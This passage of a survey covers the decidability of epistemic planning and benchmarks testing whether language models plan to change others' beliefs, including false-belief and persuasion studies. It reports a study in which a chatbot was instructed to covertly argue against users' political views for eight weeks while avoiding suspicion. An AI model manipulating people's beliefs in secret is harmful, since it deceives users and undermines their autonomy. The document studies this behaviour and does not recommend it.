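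The numbers of agents and initial worlds remain finite. Neyrand and Pinchinat also leave beliefs out of the actions' preconditions and effects, since allowing them would bring back the undecidability of propositional planning. Goals can still mention beliefs. Under these restrictions, the decidability of plan existence depends on whether effects may contain quantifiers.

With quantifiers in the effects, the problem is undecidable, and the proof needs only one agent, one world and one action. It uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A configuration of the machine is its internal state, its position and the contents of the tape. There are infinitely many configurations, and they serve as the objects of the planning problem. Let $p(x,y)$ mean that the machine goes from configuration $x$ to configuration $y$ in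 one step. A step changes only the part of the tape around the machine's position, so an automaton can check $p$. The only action has no precondition and updates $p$ as follows:

$$p(x,y) \;:=\; p(x,y) \vee \exists z\,\big(p(x,z) \wedge p(z,y)\big)$$

The action works as if everyone introduced all their contacts to one another. After one use, $p$ links configurations up to two steps apart, after two uses up to four, and after $\ell$ uses up to $2^\ell$. (Neyrand and Pinchinat give the last figure as $\ell$, which doesn't affect the proof.) The goal is that $p$ links some starting configuration to some final one. Repeating the action enough times achieves this if and only if the machine can reach a final configuration. A program that could always decide whether a plan exists could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine ever reaches a final configuration, which no program can do.

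The proof involves no uncertainty. The difficulty comes entirely from the $\exists z$ in the effect, which lets the action create a new pattern each time. A simpler example is an action that unlocks every room next to an unlocked one. Starting from room 1, it produces the patterns {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on without end.

Without quantifiers, an effect on a room can depend only on facts about that room. Suppose the caretaker locks every even-numbered room:

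$$U(x) \;:=\; U(x) \wedge \neg\text{Even}(x)$$

This action can change infinitely many rooms at once, but it must affect all rooms of the same kind in the same way. With only the two facts "unlocked" and "even", there are four kinds of room at the start. After any number of actions, the unlocked rooms consist of all the rooms of some of these kinds, so there are at most $2^4 = 16$ possible sets of unlocked rooms, and likewise for even rooms. The cellar can therefore be in at most $16^2 = 256$ states, even though it has infinitely many rooms.

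Relations between several objects work in a similar way, and the number of patterns is always finite. An automaton can read a sequence of events and track the resulting pattern. The agents' arrows also follow a regular rule, since an agent confuses two sequences only if it confuses them event by event. A finite set of automata can therefore describe everything that could happen. Whether some sequence reaches the goal is then a first-order question, which a program can answer. The same construction describes the set of all successful plans, so a program could also check whether Ann can succeed without a particular action, such as a lie.

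### The situation calculus with knowledge

Researchers combined quantifiers with knowledge long before quantifiers were added to dynamic epistemic logic. John McCarthy introduced the situation calculus in 1963, and he and Patrick Hayes wrote a widely cited account of it in 1969. The calculus is a first-order language in which a situation is a possible history of the world. $S_0$ is the initial situation, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from performing action $a$ in situation $s$. A fluent takes a situation as an argument. For example, $U(7,s)$ means that room 7 is unlocked in $s$. Raymond Reiter later showed how to write one axiom for each fluent that specifies both what changes it and what leaves it unchanged.

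Robert Moore added possible worlds to this language, and Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque worked out in 1993 how actions change them. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, in *Bounded Epistemic Situation Calculus Theories*, set out the resulting system. $K(s',s)$ means that in situation $s$ the agent considers $s'$ possible, and knowledge has its usual definition:

$$\text{Knows}(\varphi,s) \;=\; \forall s'\,\big(K(s',s) \to \varphi[s']\big)$$

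Scherl and Levesque's axiom for $K$ is

$$K(s'',do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \exists s'\,\big(s''=do(a,s') \wedge K(s',s) \wedge Poss(a,s') \wedge [SF(a,s') \leftrightarrow SF(a,s)]\big).$$

$Poss$ means that the action is possible, and $SF$ means that it gives a positive result if it is a sensing action. Suppose Ben doesn't know whether room 7 is unlocked, so he considers two situations possible. He tries the handle, and the door opens. He would have got a different result if the room were locked, so he no longer considers that situation possible. The product update would give the same outcome.

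This version has one agent, who notices every action. In 1999, Fahiem Bacchus, Joseph Halpern and Levesque generalised it to actions that an agent can mistake for others. These possible mistakes correspond to the arrows between events. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes how Reiter's solution carries over to dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about programs, and how it can be combined with epistemic logic. The dynamic logic version uses assignments, which give a fact the truth value that some formula had before the action, much as postconditions do in an event model.

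The older approach is still in use. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) builds on a logic from this tradition that reduces questions about actions and knowledge to ordinary first-order questions. One technique, regression, rewrites a question about the end of a plan as a question about its beginning. However, first-order reasoning is undecidable, so a program may run forever even when it is only checking a finished plan.

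### Limiting how much is true at once

In 2012 Giuseppe De Giacomo, Yves Lespérance and Fabio Patrizi regained decidability by limiting the number of facts that can hold in any one situation, without limiting the number of objects. Suppose Ann advertises the bicycle and an endless series of buyers gets in touch, but she never deals with more than three at a time. Only a few facts about buyers then hold on any given day. According to *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015), a program can check a wide range of claims about the future under this limit, including whether a goal is reachable. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so checking takes exponential time in the worst case.

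The restriction works because it doesn't matter who the buyers are. A day when Ann negotiates with Dora and Emil has the same structure as a day when she negotiates with two other people. A program can therefore reuse a finite set of names. It needs a name for everyone the problem mentions explicitly, enough names for the largest number of people who can be involved at once, and a few more for newcomers.

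In their later paper on knowledge, De Giacomo and colleagues apply the limit to what the agent considers possible. For each fluent $F$, there must be a number $b$ such that in every situation $s$

$$\big|\{x : \exists s'\,(K(s',s) \wedge F(x,s'))\}\big| < b.$$

One example is a hunter who visits an endless series of dungeons, each an 8-by-8 grid with a monster on one square. On arrival, the hunter knows only that the monster is on one of the 63 squares other than the entrance, and can narrow this down by smelling whether it is on a neighbouring square. A program can check that whenever a monster is alive, the hunter can eventually come to know it is dead. The limit holds because the hunter forgets each dungeon on entering the next.

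A modeller can enforce the limit by blocking actions that would exceed it, by using only actions that make at least as many facts false as true, or by letting facts fade unless something reconfirms them. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if the world stays within such a limit and the agent starts with limited uncertainty, the agent's uncertainty stays limited too, because sensing can only remove possibilities and actions that the agent can't tell apart only rearrange the objects already involved. In *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues check what can happen, from the agent's own point of view, as it acts on its beliefs.

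Without a limit on the number of objects or agents, the problem is undecidable again. Each square of a Turing machine's tape could be encoded as one fact, and no algorithm could decide in general whether a plan makes the machine halt.

### What the modeller gives up

| Restriction | Objects | Agents with beliefs | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, preconditions without beliefs | listed | listed | newcomers, and actions that require a belief |
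| Facts described by automata, effects without quantifiers, no beliefs in conditions | unlimited | listed | effects that spread from one object to another, and actions that require a belief |
| Limited number of facts considered possible | unlimited | one | long memories, wide uncertainty and beliefs about other people's beliefs |

The first restriction matters little when the people involved are known. Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues' update never adds anyone to the domain, so a new neighbour can't move in halfway through a plan. Leaving beliefs out of preconditions limits a social planner more, because the modeller can no longer make Cara's trip to the shop depend on what she believes.

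Neyrand and Pinchinat's restriction has the same drawback, and it also limits what Ann can tell Ben. Their action models have finitely many events, so they can't include a separate announcement for each of infinitely many rooms. Ann can tell Ben that some room is unlocked, and she can tell him that room 7 is unlocked if the modeller has provided a predicate true of room 7 alone. But the planner can't work out which room to name. The goal $\exists x\,B_b\,U(x)$ is easy to state, but the action that would most naturally achieve it may be missing. Neyrand and Pinchinat suggest adding action schemas, which would create infinitely many events, and believe their proof would still work under suitable conditions.

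Both approaches also rule out complete ignorance. If Ben had no idea which of infinitely many rooms was unlocked, he would need a possible world for each, but Neyrand and Pinchinat start with finitely many worlds. Under De Giacomo and colleagues' limit, he must already have excluded all but a fixed number of rooms. They say a property must be left out of the language if the agent is unsure about it for infinitely many objects. Limiting what the agent knows instead of what it considers possible might avoid this problem, but they expect it would restrict the forms knowledge could take.

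Their theory of knowledge has a single agent whose arrows obey S5, so it covers neither false beliefs nor Ann's goal about what Cara thinks Ben believes. None of these decidability results allows an unlimited number of agents with beliefs of their own, which the goal about burglars requires. A modeller can sometimes avoid needing so many agents by letting one imaginary burglar stand for all of them. If burglars can learn that Ann's flat is empty only from a notice that anyone can read, a plan that keeps this from one attentive reader keeps it from every reader. The shortcut fails if burglars can pool what they know, since one may have read that Ann is moving and another may have seen the van.

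## Whether language models plan to change beliefs

The planners described so far need a modeller to write down who can see what, or how each action changes each belief. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not. They learn from enormous amounts of text and contain no explicit logic of belief, yet they can hold a conversation or steer a simulated robot. If such a model could choose actions for their effect on what others believe, Ann could just describe her problem in a paragraph.

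Tests of whether language models plan to change beliefs need to distinguish three abilities. The first is answering questions about beliefs, such as whether Cara thinks that Ben has heard the news. The second is acting well given what others believe, for instance by not mentioning the move when Cara phones. The third, and the only one that is social planning, is acting to change what others believe, as Ann does when she sends Cara out for milk.

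Most tests only require a model to answer questions. In the classic one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, somebody moves the marble to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look. As with Harold and the food truck, a rule of thumb about where people look is enough to get the right answer. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call success on such questions literal theory of mind, and contrast it with functional theory of mind, which shows in how a model behaves towards others. They had language models play simple games with very simple partners and found that a model can be good at either kind and poor at the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a gap between knowing and doing.

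### Acting on what others know

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities on the same tasks. Their benchmark has 300 tasks in simulated 3D households, nearly all for two or three agents. Each agent must stay out of certain rooms, knows some facts that the others don't, and can send only a few messages. In half of the tasks, the agents have private goals besides the shared one.

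A goal combines physical facts with nested knowledge, up to three operators deep. One example is

$$\text{On(bowl, table)} \;\wedge\; K_0K_1\,\text{On(bowl, table)} \;\wedge\; \text{Open(cabinet)}.$$

Juneja and colleagues check that a task is solvable by translating it for a classical planner, much as Muise and colleagues do. An "observe" action adds the fact that agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table, provided that the bowl is there and agent 1 is in the room. Each "inform" action passes knowledge on and uses up one message. In the plan for this example, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table, observes it, tells agent 0 where it is, and then uses a second message to tell agent 0 that it knows this. The second message shouldn't be necessary, since agent 0 learns from the first that agent 1 knows where the bowl is. The check may therefore reject some solvable tasks. When it accepts a task, a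 planner who controlled everyone and knew every secret could complete it.

A language model writes the tasks and revises them until they pass this check and several others. In one check, agents attempt a task with all secrets shared, and Juneja and colleagues discard the task if the agents still fail. Without that check, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information.

An agent team completes a task when it meets the physical part of the goal. The benchmark turns the knowledge part into questions at the end, such as what state agent 0 thinks the fridge is in. It therefore only indirectly tests whether agents can change beliefs, through tasks where the team can't reach the physical goal unless an agent passes on a fact. The table gives average pass rates in per cent over three runs. The percentages imply 40 tasks in each set.

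| Model | Standard tasks, completed | Standard tasks, questions | Hard tasks, completed | Hard tasks, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

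The last three models didn't finish all their runs, and missing attempts count as failures.

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three runs, although the models passed the questions 45% of the time on average. The first result uses a stricter measure than the second, but even on the lenient measure the models completed only 5% of the hard tasks. On the standard tasks, however, the models averaged about 19% for both acting and answering, and the two Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. The low completion rates on the hard tasks are partly a result of the design, because the language model that wrote those tasks worked mostly from examples that models such as GPT-5.4 had failed to complete. The hard tasks' questions also seem to have been easier than the standard ones.

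Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one task, only agent 0 knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on, and each agent could send only one message. Agent 0 spent 15 turns on other jobs while agent 1 guessed the wrong cabinet and sent agent 2 there with the frame. Agent 0 sent its message after agent 2 had put the frame down, too late to help. In another task, an agent opened a fridge on turn 3 and never told the agent who needed to know. Other agents messaged partners they couldn't reach, or asked a partner to work in a room it couldn't enter. One told everybody that it was about to close a fridge that the shared goal required to be open.

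### Beliefs as the goal itself

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally test by having the model bring about beliefs, for example that Olivia believes the clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. The model can move people in and out of rooms, move objects and change their properties, but it can't tell anyone anything. One solution is to let Olivia watch the clock go into the cupboard, send her out, and then take the clock away. Some goals concern beliefs about beliefs, and some combine up to three aims. The researchers set each of 120 goals in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks.

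Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story where the goal came true and answered questions about every part of it. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | All questions right | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | under 1% |
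| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 reached more goals. GPT-5 reached 74 goals for which it got the matching question wrong, and missed 62 for which it got the question right. Forty people, who moved the characters with a mouse, did better than every model except GPT-5, though their lead over Sonnet 4.5 wasn't statistically significant. People's scores also varied less across the five settings. The models' scores changed more than people's when a hotel replaced a government building, which suggests that the models rely partly on associations between words.

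This is good evidence that at least one language model can plan for beliefs, including false and nested ones. But the task leaves out the hardest part of Ann's problem, which is giving Cara a reason to fetch milk, because the characters go wherever GPT-5 sends them and do nothing else. Muise and colleagues' planner relies on the same assumption. GPT-5 also starts with full information about what everyone has seen.

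### Finding out before telling

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames, in which the player may have to discover what a listener knows and wants. The player tries to get the listener to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts about their effects. The player knows all nine, and the listener doesn't know four of them. The player can withhold facts but can't lie.

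Suppose the proposals concern AI policy, and the listener likes safety, fast development and public trust. The listener at first prefers proposal C, and the player wants it to choose A. If the listener learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, it switches to A. If it also learns that B speeds up development and raises public trust, it chooses B. The player therefore has to reveal exactly the right two facts. A player that reveals six of the nine facts at random wins about 7.5% of games.

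The listener was a program that always chose the best proposal given the facts it had, answered questions truthfully and volunteered no other information. Players could see the program's information and preferences in the "revealed" version, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. Some of these people played a role with assigned preferences, and others followed their own views.

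| Player | Listener | Wins, hidden | Wins, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | program | 29% | 22% |
| o1-preview | program | 10–18% | 78% |
| o3 | program | 6% | 65% |
| People | person in a role | 34% | 35% |
| o3 | person in a role | 51% | 66% |
| People | person with own views | 37% | 54% |
| o3 | person with own views | 43% | 94% |

(The 2025 paper's comparisons imply different figures for o1-preview in the hidden game. Neither 2025 nor 2026 players had an easy time, and some people never won a game.)

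Against the program, both models did very well when they could see its mental states and about as well as chance when they couldn't. In their 2025 paper, Moore and colleagues attributed o1-preview's failure to not asking questions. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people revealed 0.5. People asked about everything they needed in about 40% of games, and none of the models in that paper did so in more than 23%. A hint that asking might help didn't make the models more successful. But when o1-preview had to choose on every turn between asking and revealing, it won 16 of 20 games. It could use the answers once it had them, so it had failed earlier because it didn't look for them. A symbolic planner doesn't have this problem, because the person who builds it includes asking in its list of actions.

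The newer model, o3, did ask the program questions, averaging 4.7 per game, compared with 6.1 for people. But it also revealed facts 5.3 times per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and revealing too much can lead the program to prefer a different proposal. o3 dates from April 2025, and neither paper tests a later model. GPT-5 succeeded at creating false beliefs, but nothing in that task was hidden from it, so its success doesn't settle whether newer models would do better at the hidden game.

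### Why persuasion is weak evidence of planning

In the lower half of the table, o3 won 51% of hidden games against people in a role, although it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Given the same conversations, the rational program would have sided with o3 in 2% of them. People acting as persuaders won 34% of their games with messages that would have won over the program in 2%. So o3 and the human players both persuaded people by means that the program ignored. Human listeners volunteered what they wanted to know, and may have gone along with the player when two proposals suited them equally well. These results come from small samples (18 games for the 94%), but they show that a player can win without working out what the listener has in mind.

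Larger experiments have found similar results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Elite debaters moved listeners' opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional fundraisers increased the amount people donated to charity from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, and a model increased it by 21.3 pence. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

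The models' advantage on policy questions seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for less. The researchers had also instructed the models to rely on information, which a persuader can do without considering what the listener believes.

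If language models planned around each listener, tailoring arguments to the listener should make them much more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study that found messages written for a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, and another that found personalisation added little. A model might still plan around a typical listener, using what it learned in training. Its success at persuasion can't confirm this or rule it out. A test has to change what the listener knows or wants and see whether the persuader's choices change too, as MindGames does.

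Persuading people without their noticing adds a goal much like Ann's goal about Cara, because the listener must not believe that anyone is trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). With some of them, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. A single open conversation at the end moved another group by 21 points.

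The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never encountered the subject. When the chatbot raised it, it spent about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more than twice as many of these conversations were no more persuaded. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, so the attempt to influence them wasn't fully secret.

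The small effect isn't evidence that a model can't plan. The chatbot had instructions to mention basic income at most once in a relevant conversation and to avoid arousing suspicion. After five weeks, when only a third of its targets had come across the subject, the researchers added suggested topics and economic news to the site to create more openings. A social planner would have looked for ways to create those openings itself.

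### Joining a language model to a planner

In another approach, a language model translates a description in ordinary words into a planning problem in PDDL, and a symbolic planner searches for a plan. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys such systems. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) explains that describing the actions is harder for a model than describing the initial state and goal. The method also has problems when an agent sees only part of its surroundings, because the agent can't list every object in advance.

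One argument for this division of labour was that language models planned badly, which is no longer true of the best ones. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new problems without a planner's help, while the strongest classical planner solved 234. The model did less well when arbitrary names replaced meaningful ones, but it remained competitive. None of the problems had belief goals.

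The existing hybrids supply parts of a social planner. *DEL-ToM* (2025) treats each sentence of a story as an event model and applies the product update to work out what the characters believe. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) infers what another agent wants. A language model proposes possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each of them, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities after the agent acts. That could help in the half of MindGames where the listener's mental state is hidden. There, o3 won 6% of its games, compared with 65% when it could see that state. But these systems track beliefs or infer preferences and don't choose actions to change them, so they provide no measured gain in social planning.

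EnactToM's task generator comes closest to a complete hybrid. A language model writes goals with nested knowledge, and a classical planner finds a way to reach them. Juneja and colleagues checked 50 of the tasks by hand and found that the goal required the intended depth of reasoning in 49. But they used the planner only to check tasks and didn't let the competing agents consult it. To use the planner, an agent would first have to discover the secrets that the planner receives at the start.
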